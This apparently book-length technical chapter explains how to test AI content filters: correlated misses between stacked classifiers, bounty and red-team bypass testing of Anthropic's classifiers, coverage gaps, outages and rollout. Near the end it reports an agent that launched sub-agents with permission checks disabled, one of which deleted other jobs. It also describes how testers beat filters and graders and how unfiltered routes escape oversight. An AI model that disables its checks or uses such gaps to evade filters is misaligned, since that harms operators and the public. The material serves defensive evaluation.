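To reduce misses, a company can run two filters on everything and block whatever either one flags. A violation then gets through only if both miss it. If each filter misses 10% of violations and their errors are independent, together they miss 10% × 10%, or 1%. But they still miss 10% if they both miss exactly the same violations.

Alotaibi and Ahmed give the formula for the cases in between:

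joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√( m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂) )

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two filters' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses on the same items. When both miss rates are 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% + 9% × ρ. A correlation of 0.43 gives a joint miss rate of about 4.9%, nearly five times the 1% expected if the misses were independent.

That correlation is realistic. It is the median Yang (2026) found in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* between pairs of language models filtering agent actions, when a referral to a person counted as a miss. Yang tested four such models and a set of 174 fixed text patterns on 560 actions that should have been blocked. When referrals counted as catches instead, two of the models each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but they did so in 5.2%.

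The fixed patterns combined much better with a language model. Alone, the patterns missed 13.4% of the actions. Together with one of the models they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. This result probably overstates how well the patterns work, because their developers had tuned or patched them using most of the test cases. On the 87 forbidden actions from a separate collection, the patterns missed 52.9%.

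A filter's own miss rate is a poor guide to how many more forbidden actions it will catch when combined with other filters. Yang extended the patterns with a set of rules for cloud services, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses. But the new rules caught none of the forbidden actions that had got past any three of the language models. A crude list of 50 patterns caught a few of them, even though it missed 86% of forbidden actions on its own.

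Different filters may miss the same items because they work alike or because some items are hard for any filter. Yang could not separate the two causes, and estimated that difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the overlap between the language models. The problem predates language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts Knight and Leveson's finding that independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also cites a study of code written by twelve AI models, in which a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the reliability gain it would have given if their failures had been independent. Buying filters from different vendors therefore doesn't guarantee that they will fail on different items.

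Cunningham and colleagues looked for such differences between their probe and their language-model classifiers. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two filters put all items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On a set of recorded attacks, the probe correlated less with a classifier than two classifiers did with each other. The paper gives the values only in a chart. This result is a little surprising, because the researchers had trained the probe to reproduce another classifier's scores.

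The probe and a classifier together stopped more attacks than either alone, and more than a pair of classifiers that used more compute. This is better evidence for combining them than rank correlation, which compares scores across all the attacks and doesn't give the share that both filters missed. The researchers held every system to the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, so the combination didn't do better simply by blocking more. They chose the weights using the same attacks they tested on, which favours the combination, but equal weights worked almost as well.

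Holding the refusal rate fixed matters because false blocks add up when either filter can block an exchange. Two filters that each block 0.1% of permitted exchanges will together block up to 0.2%, twice the chat service's limit. To stay within that limit, the company would have to raise both thresholds and accept that each filter would miss more violations. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around one model and tested them on harmless prompts. Based on how each safeguard performed alone, they expected the full set to refuse 60% of the prompts, but it refused 83%.

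The chat service should therefore test the pair as a single filter. It can set the two thresholds so that the pair blocks at most 0.1% of permitted exchanges, run both filters on the same 311 scams, and count those that both miss. If each filter misses 31 and their errors are independent, both will miss about three of the same scams, well within the test's limit of nine. If one filter also misses half of the scams that the other misses, about 15 get past both and the pair fails.

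## Testing resistance to deliberate bypass

A filter that misses only 5% of ordinary violations can still fail against almost anyone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent chance m of getting through, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If the miss rate is 5% and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through passes one half at 14 attempts and 90% at 45. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% raises the number needed for an even chance to 693, which a simple program can send in a few hours.

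Real attempts aren't independent, though. Someone who sends one blocked message 45 times will usually fail every time, because the filter scores the same text in much the same way, so the formula overstates the threat from careless users. It understates the threat from skilled users, who reword the request after every block and learn from the results. They may need far fewer tries, and they can reuse any wording that works.

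One skilled user can also make a measured miss rate obsolete. Suppose a scammer finds a wording that always gets past the chat service's filter and uses it for 1,000 requests a day. The service now receives 2,000 violations a day and misses 1,050 of them, or 52.5%, although the filter hasn't changed. A test set collected before that day would still show a miss rate near 5%. To find out how long it takes to discover such a wording, the company has to pay capable people to look for one.

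### Who tests, and on what terms

A bypass test makes a filter look stronger than it is if the testers have less skill, time or motivation than the attackers. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring contractors with a record of evading safeguards and running a public bounty programme, since a more diverse group will try more methods. Contractors get a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with what they extract, and bounty participants earn money only when they succeed. None of them should hold shares in the developer, because they would profit from a launch.

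Testers also need at least the access that attackers will have, including the internet, other AI models, a cash budget and anything the company plans to publish about its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues let testers word requests however they like, split them into parts and begin with the easiest. A real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order, so this freedom makes the test harder on the safeguards than a real attack would be.

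Account bans are awkward to include in the test because testers who keep getting banned spend their time opening new accounts instead of looking for bypasses. Clymer and colleagues propose leaving the accounts open and telling testers when they would have been banned. Under their proposal, a separate group measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that to the testers' total time.

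The reward has to attract people who could otherwise use or sell what they find. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal bypass of its 2025 prototype and up to $35,000 in later rounds. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in total prizes for bypassing leading companies' models. The payment threshold also matters. In the 2025 test, testers were paid for an answer once it had half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, so they had little reason to look for a stronger method.

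An attacker following a recipe may not learn for weeks whether it is correct, but a tester usually gets a grade at once. Quick feedback makes bypasses easier to find, so the test errs on the side of caution. Clymer and colleagues describe a more realistic version, in which each wrong submission carries a heavy penalty, and a stricter one, in which testers know the right answers from the start. In the 2025 test, Anthropic described the system's design to the testers, told them which of their answers had passed and let them resubmit once.

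### Old attempts and new ones

A fixed set of recorded or generated bypass attempts is easy to rerun and tests every version of a filter the same way. But it doesn't include the attempts people would devise specifically against the new version.

Anthropic ran both kinds of test on its improved filters. In the fixed test, it generated 10,000 attempts. Of these, 86% succeeded against a model that relied only on its own training to refuse, and 4.4% succeeded with the filters on. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that no single technique in this kind of test got answers to all ten questions.

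In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a model protected by the same method for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants had by the end of the seventh. One used an attack that Anthropic judged universal, and another used one that was borderline. The fixed test had not shown that a universal attack existed.

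A low success rate on old attempts can also be misleading because many of those attempts would have failed anyway. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic replayed a random tenth of the prompts from its 2025 prototype test:

| Safeguards in place | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| None | about 16% |
| Training to refuse | about 14% |
| Training to refuse and an input filter | 2% |
| Training to refuse and both filters | 0.5% |

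Even without safeguards, the model gave a harmful enough answer only 16% of the time, probably because testers had softened their questions to get them past the filters. The safeguards together stopped about 97% of the attempts that could have worked, which is good but less impressive than 99.5%, the share of all attempts that failed.

The improved filters did even better on these prompts. But as *Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges, the testers had targeted the prototype, so the comparison favours the newer version. A company should use a fixed set of prompts to check whether a filter has got worse, and an adaptive test to measure how well it resists people trying to beat it.

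### What counts as a success

Anthropic measures how much useful detail a tester obtains, because a tester who gets one vague sentence about a poison has achieved little. A language model turns answers from a model without safeguards into a rubric, a checklist of the details a useful answer would contain. A grader then counts how many of those details appear in the tester's answer.

How often bypass attempts succeed depends heavily on how detailed an answer must be to count as a success. Testers submitted 113 reports on the 2025 prototype. Nine succeeded on more than six of the ten questions when an answer needed half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, but none succeeded on more than five when it needed similar detail.

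Some questions were also much easier than others. At the lower pass mark, attackers got an answer to the hardest question past the filter in only four reports, and to the easiest in more than 30. A developer could make its filter look strong by choosing hard questions, so the test should use questions that a real attacker would need answered.

Testers can also score well by exploiting the grader rather than bypassing the filter. Many of the highest-scoring reports relied on very long answers, which earned points through volume, or on answers to a milder version of the question. *Constitutional Classifiers* concludes that the grading was probably the weakest part of the system. Experts should therefore read the answers behind every high score and judge whether they would help anyone.

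Automated graders can also err in the filter's favour. In the 2025 public test, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall, and 10% for one question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning it properly would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. Successful bypasses are so rare that even one wrongly graded submission can change the conclusion.

A bypass may also get past the filter but impair the model so much that its answers are no longer useful. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, on which it normally scored 74.2%. Under two methods that disguise both the question and the answer, it scored 32.3% and 49%. Each question had four choices, so guessing would score 25%. The first method therefore removed most of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. Someone may find a method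 that impairs the model less, so the developer should still fix the weaknesses that both methods exploit.

The most important question is whether one bypass method works for many requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* illustrates this with a multi-step project. Across all their reports, the prototype's most successful tester got detailed answers to only six of the ten questions. If an attacker needs a detailed answer at each of ten steps and has an independent 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of completing all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal bypass removes that protection, because a method that works for the first step will probably work for the others.

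### Comparing the measures

Each common measure of resistance leaves something out:

| Measure | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on a fixed set | Comparing versions of a filter on identical attempts | Omits attempts designed for the new version |
| Time to first success | Estimating the work an attacker faces | Depends on the testers' skill and leaves out those who failed |
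| Successes per thousand attempts | Comparing rounds with different amounts of testing | Falls when programs send many poor attempts |
| Cost of a bypass | Comparing products from an attacker's point of view | Changes as tools get cheaper |

Attempts can take very little effort. In Anthropic's last round, testers made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds. At that pace, they probably used programs to send many of them. If one tester runs a script that sends 100,000 useless variations, the success rate per attempt falls sharply even though the filter is no stronger.

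Hours are closer to what an attacker cares about, but a single time can be misleading. Suppose one tester spends 30 hours finding a universal bypass and then gets an answer every few minutes, while another needs five hours for each answer. The second tester gets an initial answer much sooner, but a project that requires 100 answers would take that tester 500 hours and the first tester under 40. Clymer and colleagues therefore plot a curve for each tester showing how many requests that person has completed after each hour of work. These curves can then be used to estimate risk.

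For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models in July 2026 to see how much an attacker would have to pay for reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. All four faced identical conditions, so this comparison is more useful than comparing the companies' own test results.

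### Results for Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more about bypass tests of its filters than most developers have. It received 800 applications to test its 2025 prototype, invited 405 people and counted 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. *Constitutional Classifiers* estimates their total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The more familiar figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from the low end of that range. The estimate depends partly on self-reported hours, so even the low end could be too high.

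None of the testers found a universal bypass, but the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. At that rate the chat service would refuse 4.4 million exchanges a day. A filter that blocked everything would withstand every attack, so a resistance test means little unless the developer also reports the false-block rate at the same threshold.

One report at first appeared to contain a universal bypass. The cause was a programming error that sent up to 128 more tokens to the tester after the output filter had flagged the answer. Anthropic didn't count this against the filter, which had worked correctly. But an attacker could still exploit such an error, so a company deciding whether to launch should count it against the product. The company also has to test the complete system that users will reach, since testing the filter alone would not have revealed the error.

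Cunningham and colleagues then compared four later systems. They counted a bypass as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. The intervals below come from the standard exact method for counts of rare events:

| System | Protected model | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
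| Separate input and output filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| One exchange filter | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 |
| Cascade of two language models | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 |
| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The measured rate for the last system is about a quarter of the rate for the first, but the intervals overlap almost completely. If the two systems were equally easy to beat, a gap at least this favourable to the last system would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The data are consistent with the last system's true rate being anywhere from under 1% of the first system's rate to 1.8 times as high.

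Pooling the three newer systems gives somewhat stronger evidence that they are better than the first. Testers found eight serious bypasses in 993,000 attempts. If the newer systems were no better than the first, a result that good would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. This supports checking the request and the answer together, which all three do, but it doesn't show which of the three is best. All these calculations treat attempts as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

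The time measures give a different ranking. Four of the 13 serious bypasses of the first system answered all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each of those four. The only bypass of the exchange filter that answered all eight took 100 hours. Serious bypasses of the two-model cascade took 33 hours on average, and the only one of the probe cascade took 30. By average time, the last system looks no better than the one before it. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that 30 hours was the longest minimum time for any of the four systems. But because the probe cascade had only one serious bypass, its minimum and average are the same number, and neither is very informative.

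The conditions also changed between rounds. For the two cascades, Anthropic:

- replaced four of the eight questions;
- gave testers the old questions and rubrics for practice;
- raised the top reward to $35,000;
- paid more for universal bypasses and for detailed answers, and less for methods that worked on fewer questions;
- gave testers access that didn't use up credits.

Larger rewards and practice material should have made bypasses easier to find, so the cascades may be stronger than they appear from the results. But lower pay for partial successes may have discouraged people from reporting a method that worked on six questions, which would still have counted as serious. The new questions could also have been easier or harder, and the 2025 results show how much question difficulty matters. Cunningham and colleagues argue that changing the protected model made little difference between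 the first two systems because the filters provide most of the protection. That is plausible, but nobody checked it by having the same testers attack all four systems.

Even the number of attempts depends on which users are counted. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, to exclude people who were using the programme for something else. A tester skilled enough to avoid most blocks could fall below that threshold, and their queries would not be counted.

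No one in the bounty programme for the two-model cascade found a method that made the system answer all the questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. However, a footnote reports that experts outside the programme did find universal bypasses, with substantial effort and automated tools. A company relying on the bounty alone would have wrongly concluded that nobody could find a universal bypass.

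Other expert tests have had similar results. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal bypasses in every system it had tested. The effort required varied widely. An expert needed 10 minutes to get dangerous biological answers from one leading system and more than seven hours to get them from another released six months later. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

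The same system could also be strong in one area and weak in another. AISI often found it much easier to get past safeguards on subjects other than biological misuse, and some models answered certain malicious requests with no bypass at all. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack either. In a public contest, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance. A developer therefore can't assume that a result for one subject or model holds for another.

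### What a requirement can reasonably ask

No company can promise that its filter has no bypass, but it can require that finding one takes a certain amount of work and that no bypass lasts long. The chat service might set these conditions for skilled scammers:

- *Effort.* Twenty paid testers with proven skill each spend 40 hours attacking the complete product. None finds a single method that gets usable answers to more than five of eight scam requests.
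- *Repair.* The company stops any bypass that testers or outsiders report within three days, or switches off the affected feature until it can.
- *Retest.* After a repair, new testers try to revive the bypass, and the company reruns a set of recorded attempts that its engineers have never seen.
- *False blocks.* The filter still blocks at most 0.1% of permitted exchanges after each repair.

The effort and repair limits together determine whether a bypass is profitable. If a bypass takes 40 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour, it costs $4,000 to find. A scammer who makes $500 a day from it loses money if the company repairs it after three days, and makes a profit if it lasts more than eight. The deterrent is weaker if scammers share the cost, since ten of them would pay $400 each and recover the money on the first day. The company must also count repair time from the first use, because scammers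 earn money from a bypass before anyone notices it.

For more serious harms, the repair time should depend on how quickly someone could use the bypass to cause damage. Clymer and colleagues use one month as an arbitrary example. In their simulation, risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal bypass appeared, because a novice needed a long time to complete a dangerous project. They note that a month would be far too slow for a harm that takes only a few days to cause.

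A company can test its repair process before launch. When a tester finds a bypass, Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of it and giving each to a different tester. The developer repairs the filter as it would in normal operation, and the testers see how many more answers they can get. This shows whether the repair stops the general method or only the exact wording the first tester used.

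The block rate of over 99% for Claude Fable 5's new classifier applies only to the technique that Amazon's researchers reported. Testers would need to try new variations of it and different methods to find out how much harder the model had become to bypass.

The recorded attempts, like any test set, must not be used in the repair. Cunningham and colleagues split their data by tester, so their test set of about 7,000 exchanges came only from testers whose work was never used in training.

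### Why passing doesn't prove that no bypass exists

Testing can prove that a bypass exists but can't rule one out, because other people, or the same testers with more time, might still find one. If all 20 of the chat service's testers fail, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of similar testers would succeed in 40 hours. If 5% would succeed and 200 such people attacked the service after launch, about ten would find a bypass.

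Small tests are especially weak when few people can find a bypass. Only one of the 339 participants in Anthropic's public test found a clearly universal bypass. A company that had picked 20 of them at random would have had about a 94% chance of leaving that person out. Hiring people with a strong record improves the odds, but nobody can tell in advance who will find such a bypass.

Testers can't try attacks that haven't been invented yet. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal bypasses of the best-defended systems. An unchanged filter that had passed every test in January would have faced a new kind of attack a month later. A pass should therefore have an expiry date, and the company should retest when the protected model changes, when someone publishes a new technique, and at fixed intervals.

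## Coverage, speed and behaviour when the filter fails

Error-rate tests and bypass tests both measure how a filter handles the items that reach it. In a live product, some items take a route with no filter, and others arrive while the filter is down or too slow. If unchecked items go through, the share of violations that the product stops is

share caught = coverage × availability × (1 − miss rate)

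Coverage is the share of relevant traffic that passes through the filter. Availability is the share of that traffic for which the filter returns a decision in time.

Suppose the chat service's filter just meets its 5% miss limit, 99% of exchanges go through it, and it is available 99.9% of the time. It then catches 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.95, or 94.0%, of violations and misses 6.0%. About 60 scams a day get through, more than the 50 the fraud team can follow up, so the filter fails in the product even though it passed its own test.

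To keep the total at 5% with that coverage and availability, the filter could miss at most 3.9%. If coverage fell below 95%, the total would exceed 5% even with a perfect filter. The company should therefore divide the 5% between coverage, availability and miss rate before testing. For example, coverage of 99.5%, availability of 99.9% and a miss rate of 4% give a total of 4.6%. Testing for a 4% miss limit instead of 5% raises the number of violations the filter must catch without a miss from 59 to 74.

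The formula assumes that violations are as common in unfiltered traffic as in filtered traffic. Scammers who discover an unfiltered route will move to it, so coverage should be measured as the share of violations that reach the filter. If the unfiltered 1% of traffic carries 10% of the scams, the product misses 14.6% of all scams.

### Eleven months without a filter

The clearest public example of a coverage gap comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web, until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges there, and most of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

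A flag meant only for internal use caused the gap, and because it also stopped logging, nothing reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that an attacker could probably have been hired by one of those vendors. The Next Web doesn't explain how Anthropic discovered the gap.

Anthropic then had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, working on the same platforms, had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's close reading, the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62. Anthropic also argued that serious help with a weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks.

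This is fairly good evidence that nobody openly used the gap to work on a weapon. It is weaker evidence about disguised requests, because Sonnet 5 has its own miss rate. Anthropic knows which conversations came from the red-teaming exercises, so it could estimate that rate by counting how many of them Sonnet 5 marked. The review was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts.

The gap also undermined an earlier safety assessment. In February 2026, while the classifiers were still off for contractors, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low". A blog post, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), notes that this assessment did not cover the contractor platforms. Anthropic has since changed the rating to "low".

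In the chat service, a gap of this size would be easy to overlook because the filter's results on every other route would look normal. Spread over eleven months, 133 million exchanges is about 400,000 a day, or 4% of the service's traffic. Coverage would fall to 96%, and a filter that misses 5% of the violations it checks would let through 8.8% of all violations.

Anthropic's main concern was that similar gaps might exist elsewhere, and the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers this the right concern. If someone claimed to have bypassed the classifiers, thezvi would see a good chance that they had found a route with no classifier, rather than wording that a classifier fails to catch. A bypass test confined to the main product would miss such a route.

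### Fail open or fail closed

When a filter is down, a product that fails open lets items through unchecked, and one that fails closed blocks them. Availability of 99.9% allows about nine hours of downtime a year. If the chat service fails open, it misses on average 0.1% of the violations it would otherwise catch. If it fails closed, it blocks on average about 10,000 permitted exchanges a day, which doubles its false blocks and exceeds the 0.1% limit.

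The cost rule for thresholds also applies here. During an outage, the service knows only that one exchange in 10,000 is a scam. That is far below the 0.5% at which blocking becomes worthwhile, so the service should fail open. A one-hour outage at average traffic compares as follows, with each missed scam again counted as 200 wrongful blocks:

| Response | Scams let through | Permitted exchanges blocked | Weighted total |
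|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fail open | 42 | 0 | 8,300 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 416,600 | 416,600 |
| Backup filter that catches 60% and wrongly blocks 0.5% | 17 | 2,100 | 5,400 |
| Normal operation, for comparison | 2 | 417 | 830 |

When the main filter fails, even a crude backup, such as a list of phrases from known scams, is better than blocking everything or letting everything through. The backup has to run on separate machines and take its settings from a separate place, or the fault that stops the main filter may stop the backup too.

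The answer changes for weapons. With 20 serious requests a day for help with a nerve agent, failing open 0.1% of the time would let through about seven a year, but the company tolerates only one. Blocking all traffic during an outage is worthwhile if a missed request is at least 500,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, which is plausible for a weapon that could kill thousands. But the service can do better by blocking only chemistry questions, which a simple word list can roughly identify. If all 20 dangerous requests are among the day's 100,000 chemistry questions, blocking those questions is worthwhile if a missed request is at least 5,000 times as bad as a wrongful block.

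Other intermediate choices depend on the product. An email service can hold messages for ten minutes, but a chat user won't wait that long. A company can switch to a less capable model that couldn't give useful help with a weapon, much as Anthropic reroutes flagged requests from its Fable models. It can also turn off only the risky features, such as file uploads. An agent should usually pause, because wrongly deleting a database may do far more harm than a few minutes' delay. The agent can ask the user to approve urgent actions, as long as the user is not the person the filter is meant to stop.

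Failing open, or letting content through when the filter fails, is defensible when each miss does little harm and attackers can neither cause nor predict the failure. If a scammer can crash the filter by sending it a strange file, failing open lets them get any content through.

If the filter fails closed, an engineer facing millions of locked-out users may turn it off, so the company should decide in advance who is allowed to do that and for how long.

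### Inputs the filter can't process

A filter can be running normally and still be unable to check a particular item. The product should not fail open in these cases, because users choose what they send and could send such items deliberately. The filter should be able to process anything the protected model can, and the product should block everything else from reaching the model.

The most common problem is that prompts are too long for the filter. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber uses to keep its customer-facing agents on their intended tasks. The filter accepts at most 4,096 tokens, including its own instructions. About 2.1% of production prompts exceed that limit, and the system rejects them before they reach the filter's model.

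If 2.1% of the chat service's prompts are too long for the filter, the product must handle 210,000 unchecked exchanges a day. Blocking them would put false blocks at about 21 times the limit. Allowing them would cut coverage to 97.9% and let anyone escape the filter by pasting in a long document. Pal and colleagues report that in production the filter wrongly blocks under 1% of legitimate traffic and wrongly allows under 2% of what it should block. Those figures probably cover only the prompts the filter processed, since blocking or allowing all the overlong ones would push one of the rates above its stated bound.

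If the filter checks only the beginning of a long input, an attacker can put the forbidden request at the end. The service can split the input into overlapping pieces, but each piece adds to the risk of a false block. If the false-block rate is 0.1% per piece, a ten-piece document has up to a 1% chance of being wrongly blocked. Splitting also hides violations whose parts are far apart. A slower filter that accepts long inputs avoids both problems. If the company can't afford one, the service can ask the user to shorten the text.

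Unsupported languages are harder to notice because most filters return a score for any text. A filter trained on English may give nearly every Swahili message a low score. The records will then show full coverage, even though the filter is little better than guessing. The company should count a language as uncovered until the filter has passed a test in it. Until then, the service can translate messages before checking them or send them to a model that handles the language.

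File types need a similar list. A text filter can't check a photographed letter or a voice recording until something extracts the words, and extraction loses any visual content. Adding image uploads to a product can therefore lower coverage even if the filter stays the same.

When a service streams an answer, the user reads the beginning before the model has written the end. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second and an answer has 500. Checking the complete answer before showing any of it makes the user wait at least ten seconds. If the service checks and releases the answer in blocks of 50 tokens, and each check takes a tenth of a second, the first words appear after 1.1 seconds. The filter should check each new block together with everything before it, but it may still recognise a violation only after the user has received part of the prohibited text.

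The service could also show text immediately and delete it if the filter flags it. That is acceptable for swearing, but a user can copy a poison recipe before it disappears.

### How fast the filter must be

A filter that checks items before delivery makes every user wait, so the company needs a limit on latency, the time each check takes. Engineers set this limit on percentiles because an average hides the slow cases. If the 90th percentile is 60 milliseconds, 90% of checks finish within that time.

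Pal and colleagues allowed their filter a small, fixed share of the application's total response time, which limited each call to the filter's model to 100 milliseconds at the 90th percentile. They tested it on one accelerator chip at loads from 5 to 50 requests a second. The 90th percentile stayed between 57 and 61 milliseconds, but the 99th rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds and crossed 100 at 30 requests a second. The chip was never more than 65% busy, so monitoring its workload alone would not have revealed the slow calls. These times exclude network and application delays, which users would notice.

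Three features made the filter fast. It answers with a single token, "allow" or "block". About 93% of its input is instructions that are the same every time, so the system can save the results of processing them and reuse those results. The length limit keeps very long prompts from delaying the others.

The speed limit also affected accuracy. The model Uber deployed wrongly approved 15% of a set of generic attacks, while an alternative approved 7%. The alternative's median time was 150 milliseconds, against 95 for the deployed model in the same comparison, and it wrongly blocked slightly more harmless requests. A smaller model took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49% to 67% of harmless requests. Models that Pal and colleagues accessed through OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers could not consistently meet the limit. A company that sets a latency limit without checking such figures may unknowingly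 let more attacks through.

The latency limit is a target for normal operation, while a timeout is the point at which the product stops waiting and fails open or closed. The timeout should be well above the latency limit. At 50 requests a second, slightly more than 1% of Uber's calls would exceed a 100-millisecond timeout. An exchange needs one check on the request and another on the answer, so about 2% of exchanges would have at least one timeout if the delays were independent. If the chat service failed closed on those exchanges, it would block 20 times as many as its false-block limit allows.

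The 90th and 99th percentiles are too coarse for choosing this timeout. If timeouts may account for a tenth of the false blocks the chat service allows, only one exchange in 10,000 can time out, so the company has to measure the 99.99th percentile of check times. A timeout of one second might be enough, but only a load test can show whether it is.

The chat service handles about 116 exchanges a second on average, which means 231 checks a second. If the busiest hour brings three times as many, the filter must handle about 694 a second. That would take 24 accelerators like Uber's, each handling just under 30 checks a second. If a quarter of them failed at the peak, each of the others would receive nearly 39 a second, and more than 1% of checks would probably take over 100 milliseconds. Retrying slow checks would add to the load when capacity was already short.

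### Checks before launch

The company should test coverage, outages, load and exemptions before launch, using the complete product.

The inventory should list every route to the model, including the website, mobile apps, the API, partners' products, scheduled jobs, staff tools, contractor platforms and test systems. It should also list access keys. According to rud.is, contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform in April 2026 to get a key to several Anthropic models, and one of the models was reachable that way for about two weeks.

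Building the list from the model servers' records is safer than relying on people's memories or a search. Anthropic learned this when it looked for security tests in which Claude might have had internet access. An AI agent's search produced about 141,000 transcripts, in which the company found three incidents. The search had missed another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, and Anthropic then widened it to about 481 million transcripts.

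*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends two checks that apply here. The first is to send known violations through the filter regularly and treat any that get through as a sign that the defence has failed. The chat service should do this for every route, language and file type it supports. The second is to compare the number of items entering the system with the number leaving it. If the model answered 10 million exchanges and the filter recorded 9.9 million decisions, coverage is 99% and someone has to account for the other 100,000.

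Engineers should test outages on a copy of the product by stopping the filter, slowing it down, making it return errors, and cutting off one data centre. Each route, including the backup filter, should respond as the written requirement specifies. Engineers should also check that normal filtering resumes afterwards, since a temporary switch to fail open can easily become permanent.

The load test should replay the busiest expected hour with a realistic share of long inputs and some machines turned off. The filter passes if latency, timeouts and both error rates stay within their limits. The test includes error rates because a system that sends overflow to a simpler filter may stay fast but miss more violations.

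Every setting that weakens the filter, such as an exemption, needs an owner, a reason and an end date, after which filtering resumes automatically. Engineers can check that it does by moving the clock on a test copy past the end date and sending a known violation through the exempted route. No single setting should turn off both blocking and record-keeping.

Old exemptions can spread unintentionally. In another incident at Anthropic, an employee whose AI use was outside the company's monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Following outdated instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. The company noticed only because of the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic's *Improving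 our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company is building to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

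## Trial runs on live traffic and monitoring afterwards

A filter that has passed its tests on a copy of the product has still never affected a real user. The chat service should introduce it in stages and move on only when the previous stage has gone well:

| Stage | Shortest sensible run | Result that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of old traffic | One stored week, about 70 million exchanges | Flag rate above 0.11% |
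| Shadow run | Four weeks | Either error rate over its limit in a main language, or more than one exchange in 10,000 timing out |
| 1% of users | Two weeks | One kind of honest work keeps failing, or clearly more users leave than in a comparison group |
| Everyone | No end date | Any of the above, or known violations getting through |

### From a replay to full release

In a replay, engineers run the new filter on stored exchanges and compare its decisions with the old filter's. This can rule out a bad filter before anyone labels the exchanges. Only about 0.01% of exchanges are scams, so a filter that flags more than 0.11% of traffic must be blocking more than 0.1% of permitted exchanges.

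A replay can't show what would have happened after a block. If the new filter would have stopped a conversation at the third exchange, the user would not have sent the later messages in the record and might have sent different ones. Replaying old conversations through a probe is also awkward, because engineers have to run the main model again on the text unless the company stored the activations.

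A shadow run uses current traffic under real load, so it also measures latency, timeouts and coverage. The service handles 17,000 exchanges, enough for the false-block test, in about two and a half minutes, but those exchanges would all come from one time of day. The miss rate takes far longer to measure. With ten Swahili scams a day, the run needs to last at least about a month. Even a month in autumn won't include Christmas charity appeals, genuine or fake.

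Live traffic can differ a lot from the data used to set the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set their exchange filter to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but it refused only 0.038% of live traffic. Their final system flagged 0.05% in its month-long shadow run. These differences favoured users, but a filter on another service might refuse more live traffic than intended. A shadow run is also a weak test of resistance to attack, because users never encounter a block they might try to get around.

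Pal and colleagues used Uber's shadow run both to measure the filter and to improve it. A language model had drafted a list of requests to permit from the agent's code and product requirements. The shadow run revealed legitimate requests that the list didn't cover, and the team added them. A company that does this needs another shadow run on fresh traffic, because it has tuned the filter to the traffic from the first.

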